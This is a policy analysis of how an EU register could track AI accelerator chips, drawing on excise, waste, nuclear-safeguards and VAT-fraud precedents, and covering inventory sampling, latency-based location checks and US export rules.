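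Both the marking and the electronic paperwork took longer than planned. Companies were supposed to start tracking by April 2012, but manufacturers and users asked for a postponement because they first had to develop and test a common software and scanning system, according to the trade magazine Aggregates Business. Marking became compulsory in 2013 and data collection in 2015. The Commission decided in 2010 to set up SCEPYLT, the electronic system for approving transfers. Britain joined it in October 2016, but its safety regulator, the HSE, had to keep issuing paper documents as well, because the electronic version worked only if every country on the route used it (HSE, 2016). A chip register with optional membership would have the same problem whenever a server went to a country that hadn't joined.

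The same directive has a lighter procedure for ammunition, which might also suit established chip dealers. A member state can give a dealer a three-year authorisation to send ammunition to dealers in other member states without asking permission each time. The dealer must still report the details of every shipment before it leaves, and the authorities must pass them to the destination country no later than the transfer.

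### Waste: proof of arrival, then proof of treatment

The Digital Waste Shipment System (DIWASS) began operating on 21 May 2026. It covers waste shipments that need the authorities' prior consent, including hazardous waste, mixed household rubbish and anything going for disposal. The company arranging the shipment opens the record by submitting a notification, and the authorities in the countries concerned decide whether to allow the shipment. The company also needs a financial guarantee large enough to pay for returning the waste and dealing with it properly if something goes wrong.

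The receiving plant closes the record by confirming that the waste has arrived and later certifying that it has been recovered or disposed of. If the shipment can't be completed as agreed, the company that arranged it normally has to take the waste back. If the company doesn't, the authorities can draw on the guarantee.

A chip register could use the second certificate to close the entries for scrapped accelerators. Old servers sent to another member state for recycling are often legally waste too, so the recycler could include the waste document's number in its report to the register.

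DIWASS has been running for little more than six months, so the useful evidence is about its launch. Companies may keep using paper until 31 December 2026 for "green-listed" waste, which is non-hazardous waste sent for recovery. The German Federal Environment Ministry says the Commission proposed this delay on 27 March, less than two months before the start, because the technical documentation was late. The European Commission's *EU's new Waste Shipment Regulation and DIWASS digital platform go live* (2026) gives 2024 figures of 50 million tonnes for green-listed waste moving within the EU and 26 million tonnes for waste that needs consent. About two-thirds of these shipments by weight could therefore stay on paper.

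The design of DIWASS is still worth copying. According to the European Commission's *What is DIWASS*, companies and authorities can use a central website or connect their own software to it. A repair shop that moves ten accelerators a year could report them by hand on the website, while a large distributor's warehouse system could send its reports automatically.

| System | Who opens the record | Who closes it | If no receipt comes |
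|---|---|---|---|
| Excise goods | Sender, before dispatch | Receiver, within five working days | Duty falls due after four months |
| Explosives | Buyer, before dispatch | Nobody, under the transfer rules | No automatic consequence |
| Waste needing consent | Company arranging the shipment, before dispatch | Receiving plant, on arrival and after treatment | Return of the waste, with a guarantee behind it |
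| Nuclear material | Sender, up to 15 days after the month ends | Receiver, by the same rule | Special report once somebody suspects a loss |

Euratom's is the only one of these systems in which the authorities usually learn of an internal transfer afterwards. The delay is tolerable because there are few nuclear operators and the authorities know all of them. The chip trade is more like the trade in spirits, because it includes brokers, refurbishers and newly founded companies.

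### Missing traders

Computer chips have already been central to one of the EU's most expensive frauds, which exploits the way VAT works between member states. When a Dutch company sells goods to a VAT-registered company in Poland, it charges no VAT. The Polish buyer declares the tax in its own return and normally deducts the same amount, so it pays no net VAT on the purchase. The buyer then charges Polish VAT when it resells the goods at home, and is supposed to pay that VAT to the treasury.

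In missing-trader fraud, the buyer collects the VAT and disappears. If the goods then leave Poland and come round again, people call it a carousel. Here is one round with invented prices and Poland's VAT rate of 23%:

| Sale | Price before VAT | VAT charged | What happens to the VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch company to A, in Poland | €1,000,000 | None | Nothing to pay |
| A to B, in Poland | €950,000 | €218,500 | A disappears with it |
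| B to C, in Poland | €960,000 | €220,800 | B pays the treasury the difference, €2,300 |
| C to the Dutch company | €980,000 | None | C reclaims €220,800 |

The treasury receives €2,300 and pays out €220,800, a loss of €218,500. The chips are back in the Netherlands and can be sent through the chain again. A sold them at a loss of €50,000 but kept the VAT. B may be an honest company that noticed only a good price, or it may be there to make the chain harder to follow.

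Processors suited this fraud because they are small, valuable and easy to resell, and a van can carry millions of euros' worth. They appear in the leading court cases. The European Court of Justice's Optigen judgment of January 2006 concerned British companies that bought chips in Britain and sold them to buyers in other member states. The court decided that a trader keeps the right to deduct VAT if it neither knew nor could have known of a fraud elsewhere in the chain. Six months later, in the Kittel judgment, which involved a Belgian dealer in computer components, it decided that a trader who knew or should have known of the fraud loses that right.

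Official estimates of the losses vary widely, as one would expect with a crime disguised as normal trade. HMRC put Britain's losses at £2 billion to £3 billion in 2005–06. Europol, the EU's police agency, has spoken of €40 billion to €60 billion a year for the whole EU, while a more recent study for the Commission estimated €12.5 billion to €32.8 billion. Fraudsters still often use electronics. In 2022 the European Public Prosecutor's Office announced an investigation into a network selling phones, tablets and earphones, with estimated losses of €2.2 billion.

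Governments have tried several remedies:

- Since 2003, Britain has been able to make a buyer of phones or computer chips jointly liable for unpaid VAT if it had reasonable grounds to suspect that the tax would go unpaid. Traders challenged the law, but the European Court of Justice accepted the principle in 2006.
- British officers recorded the identity numbers of phones they found at freight forwarders, which let them recognise handsets that came through again.
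- From June 2007, Britain applied a "reverse charge" to phones and chips. The business buyer, not the seller, now accounts for the VAT on a domestic sale, so A in the table would never have the €218,500 in its hands. EU law lets other member states do the same for processors that nobody has yet built into a finished product.
- From July 2030, businesses will have to report sales between member states electronically, invoice by invoice.

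The reverse charge is the most convincing of these measures because it leaves fraudsters no VAT to steal, rather than trying to catch them. HMRC's later estimates of the fraud were much lower, but the fraudsters also moved on to other goods. By 2009 they were trading carbon emission allowances, which need no physical transport, and Europol put the losses from those at about €5 billion in 18 months. If an EU register covered only the best-known data-centre accelerators, dealers with something to hide would presumably switch to the next model down.

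A register would make a carousel of real chips fairly easy to spot, because the same serial numbers would keep coming back to Poland. It would also expose invented chips if its operators could check the numbers against the manufacturers' lists. A trader who vanishes is harder to deal with, because Company A might report its purchases perfectly until it disappeared.

Customs data can't entirely fill the gap, even when procedure 42 requires the importer to name its customer. *ECA* (Wahl, 2025) reports that EU auditors found gaps in the law and serious shortcomings in member states' checks on simplified import procedures. *EU auditors* (The Brussels Times) reports that tax and customs authorities in different countries still have problems sharing data. The Polish customer's number on a Dutch customs declaration is therefore a useful lead that somebody still has to check.

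### When two countries' figures disagree

Trade statistics offer a rough test of how well two countries can record the same movement of goods without customs. In principle, the Netherlands' recorded exports to Poland should be close to Poland's recorded imports from the Netherlands. Statisticians call these mirror figures. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, total recorded exports between member states have consistently exceeded total recorded imports since the single market began in 1993. The import total should be higher, because import values include more of the transport costs.

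Much of the gap has innocent causes. Small traders don't have to report, companies choose different commodity codes for the same goods, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January. Fraud also contributes. In a carousel, the company that exports the chips reports the sale because it wants its VAT refund, while the missing trader reports nothing. British statisticians concluded in 2003 that this had distorted the national accounts, and they raised their estimate of imports for 2002 by about £11 billion. That figure covers phones, chips and everything else in the carousels, so it doesn't give an error rate for processors alone, but it shows how large the gap can become when one party has a reason not to report.

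Since 2022, statistical offices have exchanged exporters' individual records, and a country may use other member states' data to compile its own import figures. This saves companies a lot of form-filling and should make import and export figures agree better. It also makes that agreement less informative, because both figures may come from the same exporter's report.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also compares declarations. Each year, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention tell it how much of certain chemicals with both civilian and military uses they imported from and exported to each country. The OPCW checks whether one state's exports match the other's imports, and its annual reports show that they often don't. States declare yearly totals instead of single shipments, so if one declares 40 tonnes and the other 25, there is no consignment number to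 follow. The discrepancy may arise because the two states used different codes or recorded the goods in different months, or because of a trading company that never saw the goods or a small importer that didn't know about the rule.

The EU's internal market very probably makes this worse. Governments elsewhere can search their customs declarations for the chemical. A delivery from Belgium to France has no customs declaration, so both governments depend on companies to know that the chemical is on the list and to report it. An EU chip register made up of 27 national totals would have the same problem, and it would usually be impossible to tell which accelerators caused a difference of 300.

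### Accelerators sold on

Court and government records from the United States and Singapore already describe resellers diverting accelerators.

In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the Texas company Hao Global and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 accelerators. They used false shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN".

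Singapore prosecutors charged three men in February 2025 with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The transactions totaled about $390 million. The government said Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which had sent them on to Malaysia. It said it did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination.

Neither route went through the EU, but both would be possible there, and the Singapore case in particular resembles the story of the Polish shell company. The first sale goes to a real company at a real address, with proper invoices, and the false statement is about where the goods go next. A register that only matched shipments with receipts would show a successful delivery, then lose track of the goods when the reseller failed to report the next shipment. The American relabelling would have fooled anyone who read only the outside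 of a box, but not a buyer who switched on the servers and read the identifiers from the chips.

### What a chip register could borrow

Licensing dealers looks the most useful. The excise system issues a reference code only if both traders are in SEED, so an unchecked company can't receive untaxed goods. A chip register could likewise move accelerators onto the transit list only after checks confirmed that the buyer existed and had somewhere to put them. Occasional buyers need not go through the whole procedure, because excise law has a restricted authorisation for them, limited to a stated quantity, a single sender and a fixed period. This would suit a university buying one server. Licences have to be kept up to date, though. Dutch Customs' *Implementation of EMCS phase 4.2 on 12 February 2026* describes stricter automatic checks on temporary authorisations, 15 years after the electronic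 document became compulsory.

Most of the cost would come from the details of how the rules are applied. Companies at a Commission workshop in March 2026 said that the excise rules work in principle but that member states apply them differently, according to EU Reporter's *Summary report*. A licence from one central register would avoid some of these differences.

Guarantees are harder to apply to chips, because excise guarantees cover a known tax debt and no tax falls due when an accelerator goes missing. The law would have to set an amount owed, for instance a share of the consignment's value. If a buyer in a restricted country would pay 50% more for the 128 servers, which are worth about $32 million, a smuggler would gain $16 million. A 10% guarantee of $3.2 million would therefore hardly deter anyone, but a guarantee of $16 million might. If a bank charged 1.5% a year for it, a month's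 cover would cost the sender about $20,000, which is little compared with the price of the servers. But a bank might ask a young company to deposit the whole $16 million as security, and then only large dealers could afford to trade.

Excise traders told the Commission's evaluators that guarantees were a significant burden, even though many member states already reduce or waive them for reliable firms. 24% didn't know how the authorities calculated theirs. For chips, it would make sense to ask for guarantees only from dealers in their first year or so and from those with a record of late or missing receipts.

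Joint liability would be cheaper, since honest companies pay nothing in advance. Courts have already applied the test that a trader "should have known", and it fits the chip trade well. A seller who ships 1,024 accelerators to a two-month-old company with a rented desk in Warsaw has reason to ask questions. If the seller has checked the buyer's licence, building and power supply, it should not be liable even if the buyer turns out to be dishonest. As with guarantees, joint liability would need a penalty for the parties to be liable for.

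The easiest part of the excise system to copy may be the rule that the sender is answerable for goods without a receipt until somebody proves otherwise. If the same rule applied to accelerators, the Dutch seller would remain answerable for all 1,024 until the Polish buyer had recorded their arrival, and it would call the buyer long before an official did. Four months is far too long to wait for accelerators. Two weeks after the expected arrival date would be more sensible, with a member of staff assigned to open the file on that day, so that no consignment goes unnoticed for nearly three years as the one in the Logfret case did.

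## Checking that the chips are where the register says

If a Dutch seller and a Polish buyer both report the same 1,024 serial numbers, the register will show a completed delivery, even if the reports are false. To find out whether the accelerators are in Warsaw, somebody has to look at them or get an electronic response from them.

Euratom's method is the physical inventory, which the European Commission's rules normally require every calendar year, with no more than 14 months between counts. Without the 14-month limit, a plant could count on 2 January 2027 and again on 30 December 2028, almost two years apart. The calendar-year rule is also needed because the 14-month limit alone would let a plant skip 2027 by counting in December 2026 and February 2028.

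The operator has 30 days after the count to send two documents: a list with a separate entry for each batch, and a material balance that compares the new count with the book inventory. If the count falls in the middle of a month, the operator splits that month's inventory change report in two to show whether each shipment left before or after the count.

So that inspectors know when to come, operators send provisional dates for the count by 15 November of the previous year, and larger installations send a detailed programme at least 40 days before it. They must also keep a description of how they prepared and carried out the count, which an inspector can use to ask about a storeroom that nobody visited.

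### A count for accelerators

A chip register's counting rules could, for example, require each holder to list the serial number of every accelerator in its account area at noon on a fixed date, along with the server, shelf or crate that contains it. The register's software would compare this list with the book inventory. Staff would then draw a random sample from the list and ask the holder to prove that those accelerators were there.

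The proof would depend on where the accelerator was:

| Where it is | Quick check | Stronger check |
|---|---|---|
| Running server | The chip signs a random number remotely | An inspector chooses the server and watches the reply |
| Sealed crate | Label and seal number | Open the crate and start the server |
| Cupboard of spares | Label | Put the board in a test server |
| Repair depot | Label and repair record | Inspect the chip package |

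A seal is a numbered tag or wire that nobody can remove without visible damage. If inspectors check a crate in March and find the same seal intact the next year, they have little reason to open it again. Seals would suit warehouses and spares, but they are less convenient on working servers, which have to be opened for repairs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 data-centre GPUs in which technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, about 3.5% of eight-accelerator servers would need opening each year to replace a GPU, and repairs to fans and memory would break more seals.

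### Why everyone should count on the same day

Euratom's articles on physical inventories don't set a common date. If chip rules didn't either, a company could hide missing chips by showing the same ones at two sites, which nuclear inspectors call "borrowing". Suppose a company has 1,000 accelerators on its books in Amsterdam and another 1,000 in Warsaw, but has secretly sold the Warsaw stock outside the EU. If Amsterdam counts in March and Warsaw in June, the company can drive the Amsterdam chips to Warsaw in between and have them counted again.

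Serial numbers make it harder to pass off borrowed accelerators as the registered ones, because the company would have to relabel them and stop anyone from reading the identifiers in the chips. Checking on a common date helps even when inspectors can read only labels. The date has to be the same in every member state, and the checks in the two cities would have to take place within a few hours of each other, because a lorry can cover the 1,200 km or so between them in about a day without creating a customs record.

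Accelerators on the road at noon on the counting date belong on the transit list, and their receivers could count them on arrival. An unusually large amount of stock listed as in transit that day would justify a phone call.

Inspectors can't visit every site on the common date, but all holders could send their lists and answer remote queries that day while inspectors visited only a few sites. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a short critique of an American bill, argues that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise a company can move incriminating equipment first. Rehman adds that nuclear inspections work this way, which is only partly true, since Euratom and the plant both know the date of the plant's annual count weeks ahead. But the argument is sound for chips. Holders could know the counting date without knowing which sites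 or serial numbers the inspectors would choose. Surprise visits at other times of year would help to catch a company that had borrowed stock just for the count.

### How many chips to check

Checking every accelerator by hand would take too long, so inspectors need to know what a sample can tell them. Suppose a share m of the listed accelerators is missing. A randomly chosen one is present with probability 1 − m, and the chance that n of them are all present is about (1 − m)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one missing is therefore:

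P ≈ 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

With 1% missing and 300 checks, this gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Share missing | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The size of the stock hardly matters unless it is small. Three hundred checks work about as well for 30,000 accelerators as for 3 million, although 1% of the larger stock is 30,000 chips. (Separate findings for each member state would need separate samples.)

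The 95% means that if 1% or more of all the accelerators were missing, inspectors checking a sample of 300 would have at least a 95% chance of noticing. If they find all 300, that doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that nothing is missing.

The formula also depends on assumptions that a real inspection can easily break, such as that inspectors choose each accelerator separately. The careless Polish buyer from the earlier example has 3,024 accelerators on the books and is missing one server with eight. If inspectors choose 300 accelerators at random, they have about a 57% chance of choosing at least one of the missing eight. But those 300 would be spread over more than 200 servers, so a tired inspector might prefer to open 38 servers and check all eight accelerators in each. That makes 304 checks, but the chance of choosing the missing server is only 10%. Remote queries remove most of this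 temptation because inspectors don't have to walk from server to server.

The holder must also have no chance to prepare for the check. If it learns the 300 serial numbers a week early, it can make sure those accelerators are present, and the sample is worthless. Staff should therefore draw the numbers after the holder submits its list and allow little time for replies.

Another assumption is that inspectors will recognise every missing accelerator they check for. If convincing fakes have replaced half of the missing 1%, the share they can recognise as missing falls to 0.5%, and the chance of detection falls from 95% to 78%.

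A random sample spread evenly across the EU is a poor way to catch one bad company. If the register listed a million chips and the Polish shell company's 1,024 accelerators went missing, checking 300 chips at random would have about a 26% chance of finding any of the missing ones. A single check at the company's address would be enough. It makes sense to do extra checks on new holders, resellers and companies with late receipts, and to keep some random checks for everyone else.

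### When the inspector sees a fake

American prosecutors have already alleged a fraud of this kind. In 2026 they indicted three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server manufacturer, on charges of conspiring to smuggle chips to China, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The scheme allegedly used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that was already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who checked 300 or even 3,000 stickers there might have found nothing wrong.

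Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works and looking for tampered labels. For stronger proof, an inspector can check the cryptographic identity of a powered-on chip.

They also suggest cheaper alternatives to a visit. In a video walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the data centre while an auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Software can now generate fake video in real time, so they rate this method below a visit.

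Their more unusual proposal is the random return request. The authority picks a serial number at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby office, which checks it and sends it back. They expect this to add only a small fraction to the replacements that data centres already make, but that depends on the size of the register. If technicians replace 0.45% of accelerators a year, they would replace 450 in a register of 100,000, so 300 return requests would increase the work by two-thirds. In a register of a million, the increase would be about 7%. Meeting the deadline would also be weaker evidence of a chip's location in the EU than in an isolated country, because a courier can bring a parcel from most of the continent in 48 hours.

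### Timing a reply

A faster way to check a running accelerator is to time its answer. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it and sends it back. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A round trip of 4 milliseconds (ms) therefore places the chip within 400 km. Here is what a landmark in Brussels could conclude from such a reply:

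| Possible location | Distance from Brussels | Shortest round trip | Possible with a 4 ms reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 170 km | 1.7 ms | Yes |
| Luxembourg | 190 km | 1.9 ms | Yes |
| Paris | 260 km | 2.6 ms | Yes |
| London | 320 km | 3.2 ms | Yes |
| Warsaw | 1,160 km | 11.6 ms | No |
| New York | 5,900 km | 59 ms | No |
| Singapore | 10,600 km | 106 ms | No |

The reply rules out America, Asia and even Warsaw. But the chip could be in the Netherlands, Luxembourg or France, and it could even be outside the EU, because London is inside the circle.

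A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less than a fast one. Real cables bend and routers add delays, so a chip that really is in Warsaw might take 25 ms to reply to a landmark in Brussels. That gives a limit of 2,500 km, which includes Moscow. The owner can also add delay on purpose. Alpay and Alpay (2026) call round-trip time "one-sided evidence" in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, meaning that it can show that a chip is near but not that it is far away.

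The remedy is to use more landmarks. If a landmark in Warsaw gets an answer in 1 ms, the chip is within 100 km of it and almost certainly in Poland. Locating chips near borders is still difficult, because a chip that answers a landmark in Strasbourg in 1 ms could be in France or Germany.

Landmarks can also estimate distance more tightly by using past measurements. An unsigned technical outline, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests measuring how long signals normally take between known places, then drawing a curve that gives the likely maximum distance for each delay. About one measurement in twenty would fall outside the curve even when the chip is where it should be, so the outline recommends taking several measurements over hours or days before treating a chip as suspicious.

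This makes the estimate more useful and easier to cheat. Suppose ordinary traffic suggests that a 4 ms reply comes from about 200 km away. A smuggler with a private, uncongested fibre line could put the chip at nearly 400 km and get the same reply time. The stricter 200-km-per-millisecond limit prevents this with ordinary fibre. (Microwave links and hollow-core fibre carry signals about 50% faster, so a really cautious verifier would draw the 4 ms circle at 600 km.)

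Satellite navigation is far more precise, but someone can fake a GPS signal with equipment costing about $200, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Reception is also unreliable inside data centres. The EU's Galileo satellites can authenticate their signals, which would make faking them harder, but chip owners would have to install antennas.

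### What tests have measured

The 2024 report put the precision of delay-based methods at about 10 km to 1,000 km. Alpay and Alpay's tests on rented GPUs show why the range is so wide.

The first test of a host that was supposed to be in Sofia used 30 landmarks. The tightest limit on the host's distance from a landmark was 3,168 km, which ruled out Sydney, Tokyo and New York but not Reykjavik, about 3,700 km from Sofia. Other network information was needed to settle the matter.

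More landmarks gave much better results. A B200 was measured from 169 probes on RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measurement devices, and one probe was discarded because its result was physically impossible. The other 168 placed the B200 within 44 km of the data centre where the provider said it was. The nearest probe got a reply in 0.79 ms, so the B200 could be at most 79 km from that probe. For an older V100, 167 probes narrowed the location only to within 270 km, because the nearest honest landmark was farther away.

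Both tests rejected all 11 false locations, but those locations were scattered around the world. A more relevant test for the EU would be to distinguish Maastricht from Aachen, which are in different countries but only about 30 km apart. With a precision of 44 km, the method probably couldn't tell them apart.

A location check also has to show which chip answered, because a smuggler could move a chip and leave a decoy in Amsterdam to answer in its place. Checks usually identify the chip by its secret key, but Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that an attacker with physical access might extract it. They tried to recognise GPUs by tiny manufacturing differences instead. In their program, different parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs between GPUs.

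In a test of 24 H200s, a single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%. The result is promising, but 24 chips is a very small register. If the single-run rate held for 100,000 accelerators, each round of checks would misidentify about 1,200. The error rate would probably be higher, because there would be more chips to tell apart.

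The program also takes about 2.9 seconds to run, which is a long time compared with a reply measured in milliseconds. A 1% variation in its running time is 29 ms, enough for a signal to travel 2,900 km and back. Tee and Happel acknowledge this problem and say the running time must be consistent. For now, the fingerprint looks more useful for confirming a chip's identity than for measuring its distance.

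### Nvidia's software and the American bill

Nvidia's location-tracking software was optional at first. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* relays a Reuters report that the software would estimate a chip's rough location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, compulsory outside the United States for "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs.

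According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's location-verification tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia hasn't said when the verification requirement starts, which models it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. Voltgrid News also cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that timing a chip's replies can locate it to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best.

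The tool has some large gaps for an EU register. Nvidia says the signed identity reports the tool relies on work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which leaves out the H100s in the Polish example. The new requirement applies to neoclouds, but not to every reseller or university. A European neocloud could use its location data in US Commerce Department audits, but no European authority would receive the data automatically.

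American legislation may soon go further. A bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The bill is not yet law, but *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill.

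The bill doesn't necessarily require the timing method. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows facility inspections, company attestations or location signals. The committee's version, which Rehman quotes, gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could therefore choose periodic inventories much like Euratom's.

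The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could meet the requirements, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia's latest announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for its newer chips.

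The complaint that the technology is untested is more reasonable. Trade associations want proof that it works on a global scale before the law requires it. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system globally without deploying it. An EU register could avoid the problem by using location checks only to decide where to send inspectors for the first year or two. A false alarm would then lead to an inspection rather than a fine.

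### Privacy, security and cost

Location data is commercially sensitive, like the register's other records, and defence ministries don't want anyone mapping their data centres. But the register would already hold the address of each account area, so a check accurate to 30 or 50 km would reveal little more. Regular checks could, however, reveal when a company switches its machines on and off. Checking at random times and deleting the reply times of chips that pass would reduce this risk.

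A holder might not have to give its location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure hardware that would contact landmarks without identifying itself, work out its own position and report only that it is in an allowed area. This would be enough to show that a chip is still in the EU, but less useful for confirming that the chip is in Warsaw, unless the allowed area were drawn around the city.

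Security is a harder objection, because any software that connects to an outside server gives attackers another target. Customers also worry that a government could use the software to switch off their chips. That fear has some basis, since IAPS itself discusses disabling or slowing chips that fail a location check. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the American think tank CSIS, says the draft Chip Security Act prohibits features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process.

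An EU register could leave out remote shutdown. It could also let holders start the exchange themselves, so that they don't have to open their networks to incoming requests. Some high-security sites have no outside connection, so inspectors there would have to rely on seals and visits. The same is true of warehouses, because an accelerator in a crate can't respond to a landmark. A missing response from a crated accelerator is therefore not a sign of a problem until the buyer should have installed it.

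The timing equipment costs much less than the chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip's software would cost under $1 million and that a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the highest annual figure is less than half the value of the 128 servers in the Polish example. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, so the EU alone should need far fewer.

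Following up suspicious results could easily cost more than the equipment. Suppose the register checks 100,000 accelerators once a week and 0.1% of the checks raise a false alarm. Staff would have 100 false alarms to look into every week, most of them caused by a rerouted cable or a server that was off for repairs. If staff waited for three suspicious results in a row before investigating, they would have fewer cases, but a smuggler would gain at least two more weeks.

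## Conditions set by the country that supplied the chips

Most accelerators in the EU are American designs, and the US government regulates where they go even after a European company has bought them. It can set different conditions for identical chips in Warsaw and Amsterdam, as it tried to do in January 2025. Countries that supply uranium also attach conditions, which Euratom tracks with a label in its accounts. The label stays the same when the uranium moves to another member state.

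### A label that follows the uranium

The label, called an obligation code, shows that the Community has accepted special conditions for the material in an agreement with a third country, such as a ban on military use. Under Article 19 of the European Commission's 2025 regulation, operators must include the code in their own records, inventory change reports, physical inventory listings and any advance notification of an export or import.

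If the 350 kg of uranium that the hypothetical Dutch plant sent to Spain had come from the United States, both companies would have put the American code on their reports. The Dutch stock under that code would have fallen by 350 kg and the Spanish stock risen by the same amount, leaving the Community's total unchanged.

Uranium from different suppliers can end up in the same tank, where nobody can separate it again. The regulation allows this unless an agreement forbids it, and operators then divide the obligations in proportion to what went in. Here is an invented example in kilograms:

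| | American code | Australian code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put into the tank | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Shipped to a customer | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Lost as waste | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Left in the tank | 444 | 296 | 740 |

Operators can also exchange codes without moving any uranium. If a Spanish plant has 100 kg with the American code and a Dutch plant has 100 kg without one, they can ask the Commission to let them swap codes. The two quantities must be equivalent in properties such as isotopic composition and physical and chemical form. After the swap, the Community still has 100 kg under American conditions, but it is now in the Netherlands.

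A plant that handles material under several codes can ask to report it all under a single "pool code". It must still know the total for each obligation at all times, and it sends the Commission those totals every month.

Accelerators would need very little of this because chips can't be blended, so a code could stay on each chip's entry in the register. Exchanges would mostly cause confusion, but they might occasionally save a company from shipping identical servers in opposite directions.

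### When Washington has to agree

The *Agreement for Cooperation in the Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* between Euratom and the United States, which took effect in April 1996, sets the conditions on American uranium. None of its articles requires US consent for a transfer from one member state to another. The parties are the United States and the Community, and the agreement defines "Community" to include all territory covered by the Euratom treaty. Article 8 deals with retransfers to third countries. Under Article 10, neither party may use the agreement to impede the free movement of nuclear material and equipment within the Community.

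American uranium can therefore go from the Netherlands to Spain or France without US approval. Norway is different because it is outside Euratom. The Department of Energy's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* describes five used fuel rods, containing about 7.4 kg of American uranium and 85 g of plutonium, that a Swedish site wanted to send to a Norwegian laboratory for examination. The US government had to approve the shipment because it counted as a retransfer, which a shipment to a German laboratory would not have.

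For less sensitive material, such as fresh low-enriched uranium, the two parties exchange lists of acceptable third countries, so exporters don't need a new decision each time.

Location within the Community still matters for a few activities. The agreement allows reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel, only at facilities on an agreed list, such as La Hague in France. To add a facility, the Community tells the United States its name, type, location and capacity and confirms that safeguards and physical protection apply. The United States has 30 days to reply and can do no more than confirm receipt. These conditions apply to particular plants, and no member state has a quota.

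The agreement's initial 30-year term ended in April 2026. It renews for five years at a time unless either party gives notice. If it ended, the rules on peaceful use and on retransfers to third countries would still apply.

### One page for the whole Community

The American government receives little information about its uranium in Europe. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that Euratom gave Washington one cumulative total for all its members, then 27 as now. According to a 2010 Department of Energy presentation, Euratom's report was one page long and Japan's was 69.

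GAO objected to this because it concluded that American officials would not be able to tell which European countries or plants held plutonium covered by US conditions. The officials had expected companies in Europe and Japan to separate about 250 tonnes of it. In an earlier attempt to trace highly enriched uranium worldwide, which Congress requested in 1992, officials verified the location of only 1,160 kg of an estimated 17,500 kg, or about 7%.

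According to the Arms Control Association, the agencies called full tracking unwarranted and impractical, and the Energy Department pointed to the IAEA's inspections. Those inspections only partly address the problem, because the IAEA does not record which supplier's conditions apply to the material it checks. It might notice that uranium was missing but be unable to tell whether it was American.

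The agencies were reluctant partly because they would have to meet the same demands themselves. If the United States demanded a report on every Australian plant holding American material, for example, it would have to report on hundreds of American plants holding Australian uranium. This restraint would be much weaker for chips, because the United States buys few accelerators designed in Europe and so could demand detailed reports without having to provide similar ones.

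A supplier can ask for more than an annual total. Australia, for example, reconciles its figures with every partner each year and reports to its parliament on the location and use of all Australian nuclear material.

### A Dutch server bound for Poland

US export law treats EU member states as separate destinations for chips. Under the Export Administration Regulations, sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and giving it to a different user in the same country is an in-country transfer. Moving a server from Amsterdam to Warsaw is therefore a re-export, although EU law treats the journey as internal. The American rules can also cover accelerators made in Taiwan if companies used American technology to design or manufacture them.

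Hardware in this legal category doesn't always need a licence. At present, a Dutch seller would normally need no American licence to send 128 H100 servers to a genuine Polish customer. It would need one if the customer's parent company were Chinese or if the seller knew that the servers were going on to China. When no licence is needed, the seller doesn't have to report the shipment to the American government.

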